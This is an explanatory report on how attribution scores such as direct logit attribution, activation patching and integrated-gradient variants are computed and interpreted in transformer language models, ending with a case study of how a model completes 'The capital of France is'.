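# Case studies of residual-stream attribution in transformer language models as a test of interpretability claims

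## How a transformer builds a prediction, and what an attribution claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes those probabilities largely by adding vectors together, so researchers can ask how much each term in the sum contributed to a particular word. An attribution is a number that credits part of the prediction to one part of the network. Attributions are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which procedures a trained network carries out. Researchers often support an attribution method with a case study, in which they apply it to one sentence or task, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and treat the resulting numbers as an explanation of how the model made its prediction. People use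 the same number to make claims of very different strength, so the value of such an explanation depends first on which claim they are making.

### One prompt through the network

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that "The capital of France is" makes five tokens, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each of the five positions then has its own running vector, and every layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

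Each layer has two parts. The attention layer comes first and contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only components that move information between positions. A head at the position of "is" gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, and the weights sum to one. It multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at "is". If most of the weight falls on "France", the head has in effect copied something about France to the position where the model predicts the next word.

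The feed-forward layer (MLP) then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* as pairs of learned vectors. One vector detects a pattern in the stream and yields a single number, the activation. The neuron multiplies the other vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For example, a neuron that responds to the mixture of "capital" and "France" could add a vector that favours "Paris".

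A real model builds its answer over many layers and at more than one token position. *MicroLens* (2026) traces prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through a 34-layer model of Google's Gemma family. It uses the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in the post *interpreting GPT*. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the network and shows which words rank highest. The logit lens shows the state, Texas, at the token "Dallas" from layer 22 and at the last token, "is", from layer 25. The capital, Austin, appears at "is" after that. A second readout, the J-lens, shows Texas at "Dallas" from about layer 7. When the experimenters swapped Texas for California at that position, the model answered "Sacramento".

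To keep training stable, the network also normalises the stream before each part takes its input. LayerNorm, the older scheme, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the newer RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at "is" again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. The product with the "Paris" column is the logit of "Paris". The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore often track the difference between the logit of the correct token and that of a foil token, a wrong answer such as "London".

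### The prediction as a sum

Write $e$ for the embedding of "is", and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what the attention layer and the feed-forward layer of layer $l$ add at that position. After $L$ layers the stream there is

$$x = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l$$

and the logit of a token $w$ is

$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{x \cdot u_w}{\sigma} = \frac{e \cdot u_w}{\sigma} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{a_l \cdot u_w}{\sigma} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{m_l \cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

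Here $u_w$ is the unembedding column of $w$, with the learned scaling of the last normalisation folded in, and $\sigma$ is that normalisation's divisor. Each $a_l$ is itself a sum over heads and each $m_l$ a sum over neurons, so the split can go down to single neurons. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, the terms are independent of each other only if one holds $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does.

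"Paris" has a low probability at the start of the stream and a high one at the end, so something in between must have raised it. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from this reasoning. The formula lends itself to attribution because it gives every candidate a figure in the same unit, and the figures add up with nothing left over. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logits are also the natural unit for attribution. A component can add 2 to a logit regardless of what the other components have added, but the same 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

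The formula doesn't show how each term was computed. The vector $m_{20}$ is a single term, but layer 20 computed it from a stream that already held the output of every earlier component. If one early head had produced a different output, $m_{20}$ might have changed too. The outputs that sum to the logit are therefore not, in general, independent causes of it.

### Four claims that one number can carry

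Suppose head A, at the position of "is", adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "London". Someone who reports this may mean that A's output has a projection of 3 on the answer, that A has a direct effect on the answer, that A has a total effect on it, or that A performs a function that can be described in words, such as copying the capital of the country named in the prompt.

The projection claim describes one run of the model. The evidence for it is a record of that run and a multiplication, so it can be false only if the arithmetic is wrong. We cannot infer from it alone what would happen if A behaved differently.

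A direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces A's output and holds every other component at its value from the original run. A claim about a direct effect must state the replacement, because the effect is measured relative to it. McGrath and colleagues show that if the replacement is zero and $\sigma$ stays fixed, the direct effect of removing A is the projection with its sign reversed, and that if the replacement comes from another prompt, the direct effect is the difference between two projections. They also point out that only components at the last token position can have a direct effect. A neuron at "France" has no direct effect on the word after "is", even if the answer depends heavily on it, because its output must pass through a later head to reach the last position.

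To measure A's total effect, the researcher runs the model a second time, replacing A's output and letting every later component recompute. The indirect effect is the part that passes through later components. To measure it, the researcher leaves A's own output in place but gives the later components the values they would have taken after the replacement.

A two-component model illustrates the difference. McGrath and colleagues use $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input, $x$ is what the earlier component adds, and $f(x, u)$ is what the later component adds after receiving both. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit difference, B is a later neuron, and the researcher sets A's output to zero.

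| What B adds | Difference in the intact model | Direct effect of removing A | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever A does | 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Half of what A adds | 4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 0 while A is active, 3 when A is silent | 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

A has the same projection and direct effect in every row, but its total effect ranges from −4.5 to zero. The last row is a toy version of the self-repair described in *The Hydra Effect*, where a later part of the network makes up for the loss of an earlier one.

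These notions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought to language models. Vig and colleagues give the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, so it is a mediator. They treat a neuron or an attention head in the same way. In one of their examples, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They call this whole change the total effect.

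The same experiment can measure an "indirect effect" or a "total effect", depending on what is treated as the thing altered. Vig and colleagues treat it as the prompt, so the indirect effect is what changes when one keeps the nurse prompt but gives a single neuron the value it has on the man prompt. McGrath and colleagues treat it as the component, so in their terms this experiment measures the neuron's total effect. The rest of this report follows McGrath and colleagues' usage.

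In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a plain sum. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that, under the definitions of Vig and colleagues, the effects are guaranteed to add up only in a linear model. Vig and colleagues still found that they roughly add up in the language models they examined, and called the result surprising.

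### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output to see what changes, and its varieties differ in the replacement they use. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt. A single resampled output gives noisy results, and McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. Some researchers instead take the replacement from a run with random noise added to the embeddings.

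Activation patching inserts an activation recorded in one run into another run, with the two prompts chosen to differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three forward passes. For the French example, the researcher first runs "The capital of Italy is" and saves the output of head A, then runs "The capital of France is" for comparison, and finally runs the French prompt again with A's Italian output in place of its own. If the model shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", A's output contained information that distinguishes the two prompts. Later components recompute after the insertion, so the shift is a total effect. A variant, path patching, lets the change reach only chosen later components, so it can separate direct from indirect effects.

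The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation locates those that process the language of the text. The experiment misses components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

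The direction of the patch also matters. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by inserting its activation from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt and checking whether the answer breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient by inserting its activation from the original prompt into the altered run and checking whether the answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show why the two can disagree. In it, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the altered prompt is random words, noising identifies both the head and the neuron, because the answer fails without either. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its restored output already contains the result of the earlier steps, whereas restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

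### From an effect to a function

A total effect measured on one prompt applies only to that prompt and that replacement. Someone who says that head A copies capitals is also predicting how it will behave on untried prompts, and several descriptions usually fit the prompts already tried. Head A might copy capitals, copy any word associated with France, or favour famous cities in general. Testing it on "The capital of Kenya is" and "The currency of France is" would begin to distinguish these possibilities.

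In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that pushes the model towards the masculine article could represent either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased under the first reading but only marks gender under the second, and no sentence like those in the training data can show which reading is right.

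Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence behind them, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, they can say that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result holds for new kinds of attack. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models' explanations of their own answers. In its experiments, favourable attribution statistics were never enough to support a causal claim without a control for specificity.

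Researchers disagree somewhat about what can be known about a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims, about what the model would have produced on the same prompt if something had been changed, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Vig and colleagues stress that a model can be run on the same prompt under two treatments, whereas a patient takes only one drug or the other. These positions seem closer than they sound, because running the model settles a claim that names an activation and a replacement. A claim about what would have happened "had the model not recognised France as a country" cannot be tested this way until we know which activations carry that recognition.

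### Illustration and test

In a case study, as this literature uses the term, researchers closely examine a method's results on one sentence, task or behaviour. Case studies vary a good deal in size, and the work on gender bias that Vig and colleagues call a case study covers three datasets and several models.

A case study can illustrate a method by showing readers how to carry it out and what the output looks like, and one well-chosen example sentence is enough for this. It can also test a claim, but only if some possible result would have counted against the claim. Readers can easily mistake an illustration for a test. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that a striking picture gives people a strong sense that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and they blamed the field's difficulties mainly on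 a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses. A list of neurons that favour "Paris" on a prompt about France can have the same effect on a reader.

A paper can both illustrate a method and test it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces its method with a single sentence in which the model must choose "has" or "have", and traces the choice back to the subject, "report". It then runs the method and several rivals on datasets of grammatical contrasts and measures how highly each ranks the word that should decide the choice grammatically. A rival could have won that comparison, but the word that grammar requires may not be the word the model used. McGrath and colleagues also separate illustration from testing. After ablating single layers on sample prompts, they describe the evidence so far as "largely anecdotal", and go on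 to ablate every layer on all 1,209 prompts of their dataset.

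## How contribution scores are calculated

Three formulas recur in this literature. Write $c$ for a component's output at the last position and $r$ for the residual stream there just before the model adds $c$. Let $p_w(r)$ be the probability of token $w$ when one applies the model's final output step directly to $r$, as the logit lens does. With $u_w$ and $\sigma$ as in the formula for the logit, the scores are

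$$\text{direct logit attribution} = \frac{c \cdot u_w}{\sigma}$$

$$\text{probability increase} = p_w(r+c) - p_w(r)$$

$$\text{log-probability increase} = \log p_w(r+c) - \log p_w(r)$$

Direct logit attribution needs only the component's output and the value of $\sigma$ at the end of the run. The other two scores also depend on $r$, and therefore on everything that earlier components have written. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, propose log-probability increase for whole layers and for single neurons, partly because they wanted a score that roughly adds up when components are combined. They score every neuron of a feed-forward layer from the same $r$, the stream after that layer's attention output. Their equations leave out the final normalisation. All three scores come from a single run, without recomputing later components, so none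 of them includes indirect effects.

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so direct logit attribution can divide a head's score among the tokens it reads from. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) do this in *Summing Up The Facts* for prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they find that some heads get their score almost entirely from the subject, "The Colosseum", and others from the relation, "is in the country of". They classify a head as a subject or relation head when one share is on average more than ten times the other, and call the rest mixed heads. The division works for short prompts, but they warn that it may mislead in longer ones, where the model can move information from one token and store it at another.

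### Only differences between logits count

Part of a raw logit contribution can have no effect on the output probabilities because it raises every logit equally. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with a four-token vocabulary and starting logits of [1, 2, 3, 4]. Adding [3, 1, 1, 1] produces the same probabilities as adding [6, 4, 4, 4]. The first token's logit rises by 3 in one case and 6 in the other, but its final probability is 0.20 in both.

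One remedy is to subtract the contribution to a foil token, which gives 2 for both vectors. Another is to subtract the average contribution over the whole vocabulary (centring), which gives 1.5 for both.

The two remedies can rank components differently. If the foil for "Paris" is "London", a component that raises all city names equally scores zero on the logit difference. Chughtai and colleagues raise this problem about the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which earlier researchers had studied by taking the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The model has to predict both that the next word is a name and which name it is, but the difference measures only the second. They accept narrowing the question this way, provided that researchers state it. Centring does credit a component that raises all city names, but it gives every vocabulary item the same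 weight in the average, including the many thousands that had no chance of coming next.

### The frozen normalisation factor

Freezing the normalisation means holding $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, this makes LayerNorm linear without changing the result of the run. It causes an error only when someone reads a score as the effect of removing the component, because removal would change $\sigma$ and rescale everything else in the stream.

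Suppose that the contributions to the difference between "Paris" and "London" total 40 before normalisation, that head A supplies 10 of them, and that $\sigma$ is 10. The logit difference is then 4 and A's score is 1. If removing A's output from the final stream reduces $\sigma$ to 9, the remaining 30 gives a difference of 3.33, so the removal lowers the difference by 0.67. If A's output had pointed against the rest of the stream, $\sigma$ might instead have risen to 11, and the drop would have been 1.27. In the extreme case, a component makes the stream longer without changing its direction, and normalisation cancels its effect completely, but its frozen score can still be large. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the usual case, in which ablating one component shrinks the stream and normalisation amplifies the others,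 making normalisation one source of self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this true direct effect with the frozen score on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which constants replace the divisors in all the normalisation layers. The discrepancy was zero in that version and 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

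An error of about half the effect is large, but it may overstate the problem for case studies that use a foil. Baroni and colleagues measured only the correct token's logit, and some of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which would cancel when the foil's logit is subtracted. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) is more reassuring. It compares logit-lens scores for the most important neurons of one layer with their direct effects, measured by path patching, and finds that the two differ only in magnitude.

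Ordinary gradients account for changes in the divisor $\sigma$ to first order. According to *AtP* (2024), which analyses fast approximations to activation patching, holding $\sigma$ fixed instead reduces the error when the inserted activation has the same length as the original or points in a very different direction, but mostly increases it when the two activations are close.

Some current work omits the normalization factor. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) only multiplies a head's output by the unembedding column. It argues that because the models it studies use RMSNorm, the missing factor acts roughly like one rescaling for each token generated. A common rescaling would leave the ranking of heads at one step unchanged, but scores from different steps would not be in the same unit. The paper also tries a version with a tuned lens, a trained correction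 for reading intermediate layers, because the plain projection is biased for heads in early layers.

### Why probability increase favours late layers

If a component adds a small amount $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, then to first order

$$\Delta \log p_w \approx c_w - \sum_v p_v c_v \qquad\qquad \Delta p_w \approx p_w \Big( c_w - \sum_v p_v c_v \Big)$$

The first expression shows that log-probability increase subtracts an average over the vocabulary, as centring does, but weights each token by its current probability. The second expression is the first multiplied by $p_w$, so while the answer is still improbable, almost every component's probability increase is close to zero. The table gives the scores of a component that adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and changes no other logit.

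| Probability of "Paris" before | Logit contribution | Log-probability increase | Probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The answer usually becomes probable only in the later layers, so probability increase favors components there. In Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, Yu and Ananiadou found that the neurons ranked highest by probability increase lay in layers 23 to 31, while those ranked highest by log-probability increase lay in layers 17 to 31. To explain the difference, they took the vector at the last position before the first layer and moved it in 60 equal steps along a straight line to its final value. The log-probability of the answer rose at a roughly constant rate over the first 40 steps, and the probability rose at a roughly constant rate over the last 20. The residual stream doesn't follow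 that straight line through the layers, so the experiment shows how the two scores behave but provides very little evidence about where Llama computes the answer.

Log-probability increase is also biased, because it flattens as the probability approaches 1. Yu and Ananiadou say a better method could improve on theirs by properly crediting the deepest layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives a related reason for attributing logits instead: when the model is very confident, the gradient through the softmax vanishes, leaving almost nothing to distribute. The tradeoff, according to the paper, is that its method misses suppressive mechanisms, such as heads that write against the correct name. A plot that shows an answer "forming" at layer 25 therefore reflects both the model and the choice of score.

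### Several exact divisions of the same total

Consider a simplified example without normalisation, in which the vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "London" and "the". The stream starts with logits of [0, 2, 3]. One component adds $v_1 = [3, 0, 0]$ and another adds $v_2 = [2, 1, 0]$, so the final logits are [5, 3, 3]. The probability of "Paris" goes from 0.035 to 0.787, and its log-probability rises by 3.11.

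| Score for "Paris" | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Log-probability increase, $v_1$ added first | 2.49 | 0.62 | 3.11 |
| Log-probability increase, $v_2$ added first | 1.62 | 1.49 | 3.11 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.05 | 1.05 | 3.11 |
| Both added gradually, in step | 2.01 | 1.10 | 3.11 |
| Each added alone to the starting logits | 2.49 | 1.49 | 3.97 |
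| Each removed alone from the final logits | 1.62 | 0.62 | 2.24 |

(The sums use unrounded values.)

The logit contributions are 3 and 2 in either order. With "London" as the foil they become 3 and 1, and with centring 2 and 1, but they still don't depend on the order. The log-probability shares do depend on it, because each vector raises the log-probability of "Paris" more when it is added first, while "Paris" is less probable.

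If we score both vectors from the same start, each gets the larger share, and the sum is higher than the true total. In the last row, the sum is too low. There we subtract each contribution separately from the final logits and measure how far the log-probability falls, which gives each vector the smaller share. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) defines this kind of score for input tokens. The sum is also too low if we score both vectors from the same start by probability increase. $v_1$ then gets 0.39 and $v_2$ gets 0.12, a total of 0.51, although the probability has risen by 0.75.

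Four of the log-probability rows sum to exactly 3.11, but their values for $v_2$ differ by more than a factor of two. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right. Dividing the total requires a further rule, such as adding components in a fixed order, averaging over orders, or increasing all components together along a path. The architecture determines part of the order, since layer 20 runs before layer 21, but the heads within a layer write at the same time, and so do its neurons. Even between layers, it isn't clear why an earlier component should get more credit.

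The same thing happens in a real model. For answers that are capitals, Yu and Ananiadou report a total of 4.30 for Llama-7B's feed-forward layers when they score each layer as a whole, and 5.1 when they score every neuron separately and add the results. For answers that are months, the layer total is higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.8 for the neurons. The neuron totals also hide a lot of cancellation. On capitals, the positive neuron scores sum to 77.6, and the negative scores cancel almost all of that. The scores of the top 100 neurons sum to 6.3, more than the total for all neurons. Saying that a group of neurons supplies 80% of the score would therefore mean very little. Yu and Ananiadou instead choose between scoring methods by removing the neurons that each method ranks highest.

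### IG-Lens

Integrated gradients is a general attribution method. It moves an input from a baseline to its actual value in small steps, and at each step it multiplies the output's sensitivity to the input by the distance moved. The sum of these products is the attribution. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied it to one neuron at a time, raising the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adding up the change in the answer's probability. Because only one activation moves, that neuron receives the whole change, which is the final probability minus the starting probability. When several contributions move together, the method divides the change among them, and the "in step" row of the table was calculated this way.

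Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses the method to divide a token's probability among layers. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of the token when the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax act on a vector $h$. Choose some layers $L_1 < \dots < L_k$, ending with the last layer of the model, and write $h_{L_j}$ for the stream after layer $L_j$. The path begins at a baseline vector, the mean over the sequence, and runs in a straight line from each chosen state to the next. Layer $L_j$ gets the credit for the segment that ends at it:

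$$IG_{L_j} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{L_{j-1}} + a\,(h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}})\big) \cdot (h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}})\, da = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}})$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Summing over the layers cancels every intermediate term and leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The method doesn't freeze or linearise anything, so the sum is exact in probabilities, unlike the sum in direct logit attribution. Nguyen's default implementation adds up differences of $f$ along each segment instead of computing gradients, so the total is correct to floating-point precision for any number of steps.

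The integral also drops out of the right-hand side. A layer's score is the logit-lens probability after that layer minus the probability after the previous chosen layer, which is the probability increase of everything between those two points. Nguyen calls this cancellation elementary and sees the method's contribution as the exact sum that results. But the score also inherits probability increase's bias towards late layers.

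The analyst still has to choose the baseline and the set of layers. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", and the chosen layers are 12 to 16. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". For "H", layer 15 gets 0.70 of the final probability of 0.98, and layer 16 gets nearly all the rest. Without layer 15 in the set, layer 16 would get 0.98. For the word "capital", layer 12 gets 0.96, which covers everything between the baseline and layer 12 because layer 12 is the first in the set.

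A third choice is to apply the model's final output step to unfinished states, so the score leaves out whatever a layer contributes through the layers above it. Nguyen accepts this omission to keep the scores exact and recommends other methods for measuring total effects. He proposes, but does not carry out in the paper, a test of whether the layer to which IG-Lens attributes a prediction is also the layer whose ablation damages that prediction most.

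### Tracing what made a component write

The scores described so far don't show why a component produced its output. Head A might add 3 to the logit of "Paris" because it attended mostly to "France", but its score doesn't show what earlier in the network caused that attention. Several methods trace a prediction back to the input tokens. One is ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues introduced with the example of choosing between "has" and "have". Oh and Schuler divide the final logits exactly into one term for each input token plus a bias term. To do so, they hold the normalisation factors and attention weights at their values from the run and replace each neuron's activation function with its tangent at the actual input. "France" then gets credit for the information that heads copy from it, but the words that caused the heads to attend to "France" get no credit for that effect.

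Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, try to include that second kind of credit. They describe attention and feed-forward layers as the same operation, $\phi(S)\,U$, in which a function $\phi$ turns selection scores $S$ into weights on a set of values $U$. In attention, the score for a position comes from multiplying a query, computed from the stream at the position where the head writes, by a key, computed from the stream at the position it reads. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the values are the vectors that the head copies. In a feed-forward layer, the score is a neuron's input before the activation function, and the value is the fixed vector that the neuron writes.

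The procedure starts from centred direct logit attribution with $\sigma$ frozen, then divides each component's score in two steps. For a head, it first splits the score among the positions the head reads, according to how much the value from each position adds in the direction of the answer. It then splits each share among the earlier components that wrote to that position, according to how much each added to the selection score. For a feed-forward layer, it splits the score among neurons and then among the components that drove each neuron. The procedure repeats this for the earlier components until all the credit has reached the token embeddings. Deeper in the recursion, the target direction no longer applies, and the simplest version splits scores according to attention weights or activations alone.

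With $\sigma$ frozen, and apart from bias terms, the starting scores add up exactly to the centred logit. Because the stream is a sum, the contributions to a neuron's input also add up exactly, as do the contributions to an attention score if the query is held fixed. But softmax and the activation function are not linear, so dividing credit in proportion to their inputs is a convention, like choosing an order in the three-token example. Credit can also be passed down through the keys alone, or through the keys, queries and values together, in which case Chen and colleagues simply give each route a third.

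Dividing each contribution by their sum inflates the shares when contributions nearly cancel. If two earlier components contribute +10 and −9 to a score, one unit of credit becomes +10 and −9, and a few such steps produce enormous numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the divisor at or above a fraction $\beta$ of the summed absolute contributions, and set $\beta$ to 0.8. In this example, the divisor becomes 15.2 and the shares become +0.66 and −0.59, which sum to 0.07, so 93% of the credit is lost.

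The results depend heavily on some of these decisions. The test task uses sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Alice". Across six variants of the method on GPT-2 Small, the correct name received the most credit on anywhere from 1% to 97% of 100 prompts. Much of the spread comes from a marker at the start of the text that absorbs credit. Without it, the three variants that use only keys reach 38% to 58%, and the three that use all routes reach 98% or 99%. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that the keys-only variants discard information. They chose the 97% variant because of these GPT-2 results and then applied it to five Pythia models. In the four largest, the correct name received the most credit on every prompt, though the task was the same one used to choose the variant.

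The more interesting finding depends on $\beta$. When credit is traced for the wrong answer, "Bob", the first mention of Bob keeps much more of it than the second, which fits earlier evidence that the repetition leads the model to suppress that name. In a check on ten prompts, the gap (first mention minus second) was about +10 for every $\beta$ from 0.6 to 2, but −37 at $\beta = 0$, the only setting that fully conserves credit. The reversal probably comes from the runaway amplification that the floor exists to prevent, but the finding still holds only for a version of the method that loses some of the credit.

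Chen and colleagues also removed components from the input to later layers in the Pythia models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Within a layer, removing components that contributed more strongly to later selection scores generally harmed prediction more, with average rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96. This supports using selection scores to find which components feed into which others. The experiment did not test how the recursion divides credit among tokens.

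## The case of "The capital of France is"

In the December 2023 paper *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, Yu, Yang, Liu and Ananiadou use a case study of a single prompt to draw a conclusion about where a language model stores its knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. The 2024 version, by Yu and Ananiadou, used larger models and added ablations. The original is still a useful example because the prompt is simple and the argument goes from a few logits to a claim about stored facts.

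### One model and two foils

The model was already old and small in 2023. Baevski and Auli trained it on about 100 million words of Wikipedia for *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018). It has 247 million parameters and 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Its tokens are whole words, so "Paris" is one token. The neurons use ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

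Attribution is easier in this model because, unlike GPT-2, it doesn't normalise the stream after a feed-forward layer, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) noted in their study of it, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The divisor $\sigma$ therefore drops out of the formula for the logit, along with the error from freezing it.

The output step is slightly less convenient because Baevski and Auli split the vocabulary by frequency into bands of 20,000, 40,000 and 200,000 words. The model computes a rare word's probability as the probability of its band times the word's probability within the band, so a difference between two logits gives the ratio of the two words' probabilities only when both words are in the same band. "Paris" and "London" are almost certainly both in the first band, but a less common place name may not be.

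Yu and colleagues wanted to know what makes the model prefer "Paris" to other cities. Their two main foils were London, which is the capital of another country, and Bordeaux, a French city that isn't the capital. This is a sensible design, since each foil has one of the two properties that the correct answer must have.

They then read the cities' logits from the residual stream at the last position after every attention and feed-forward layer, and subtracted each foil's logit from that of "Paris". The change in this difference at a given layer is that layer's direct logit attribution. Attention layers 12 to 15 contributed most to the difference between Paris and London. In the upper half of the network, feed-forward layers 11 to 13 contributed most to the difference between Paris and Bordeaux.

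### From layers to a stored fact

Yu and colleagues then split each attention layer's output by the position it came from, and each feed-forward layer's output by neuron. In attention layers 12 to 15, the vectors that favoured Paris over London most strongly all came from the fourth position, "France". In feed-forward layers 11 to 13, they looked for the neurons that favoured Paris over Bordeaux. They projected each neuron's output onto the vocabulary and listed the ten tokens with the highest logits. For most of the neurons that favoured Paris, these tokens were related to cities.

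Yu (2023), in a post summarising the paper, concludes that attention layers supply the knowledge that Paris is related to France, and that feed-forward neurons supply the knowledge that Paris is a capital.

A revised version of the paper prints some token lists that show how the two parts could combine. The vector that attention layer 12 copies from "France" has "francs", "sur", "Bordeaux" and "Breton" at the top of its list. Neuron 1105 of layer 13, the most important neuron in that analysis, has "Taegu", "London", "Istanbul" and "Brussels". "Paris" is in the top 200 of both lists but in the top ten of neither. The first vector must therefore favour Bordeaux over Paris, and the second must favour London over Paris. Neither would give the right answer alone, but their sum can, as in this example with invented numbers:

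| Logit contribution | Paris | London | Bordeaux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector copied from "France" | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| City neuron | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 |

This is the most persuasive part of the case study. Chughtai and colleagues later described factual recall in other models as a similar sum of subject and relation mechanisms. The revision also includes versions of the prompt with other countries. For "The capital of UK is", neuron 1105 again raises the answer, now "London", and the top tokens for the vector copied from the country's position are "UK", "London" and "Peel". If the network stores the two parts separately, we would expect the city part to stay the same and the country part to change, as they do here.

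### "Query" and "value" neurons

So far the analysis covers only neurons that directly favour the answer, which Yu and colleagues call "value" neurons. They call a component a "query" if it helps activate a value neuron in a later layer, whether or not its own output favours "Paris".

Yu and colleagues find the queries by dividing a neuron's input among the earlier components. If $k$ is the vector with which the neuron detects its pattern, a component that wrote $v_i$ to the stream gets the score $v_i \cdot k$, and the scores add up to $x \cdot k$ for the whole stream $x$. The neuron's actual input is not exactly this sum, because the model normalises the stream before it reaches the neuron. They fold the normalisation's learned scaling into $k$, compare the result with the actual inputs, and find a roughly linear relation.

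By this score, the part of attention layers 9 to 11 that comes from the second position, "capital", is the main activator of the city neurons. In the revised version, the top tokens of that part of layer 11 include "capital", "capitals" and "cities". Yu and colleagues also ranked all feed-forward neurons both as value neurons and as query neurons. Most of the top 100 value neurons were in the upper layers, mainly 11 to 13, while the highest-scoring query neurons were concentrated in layers 0 to 3.

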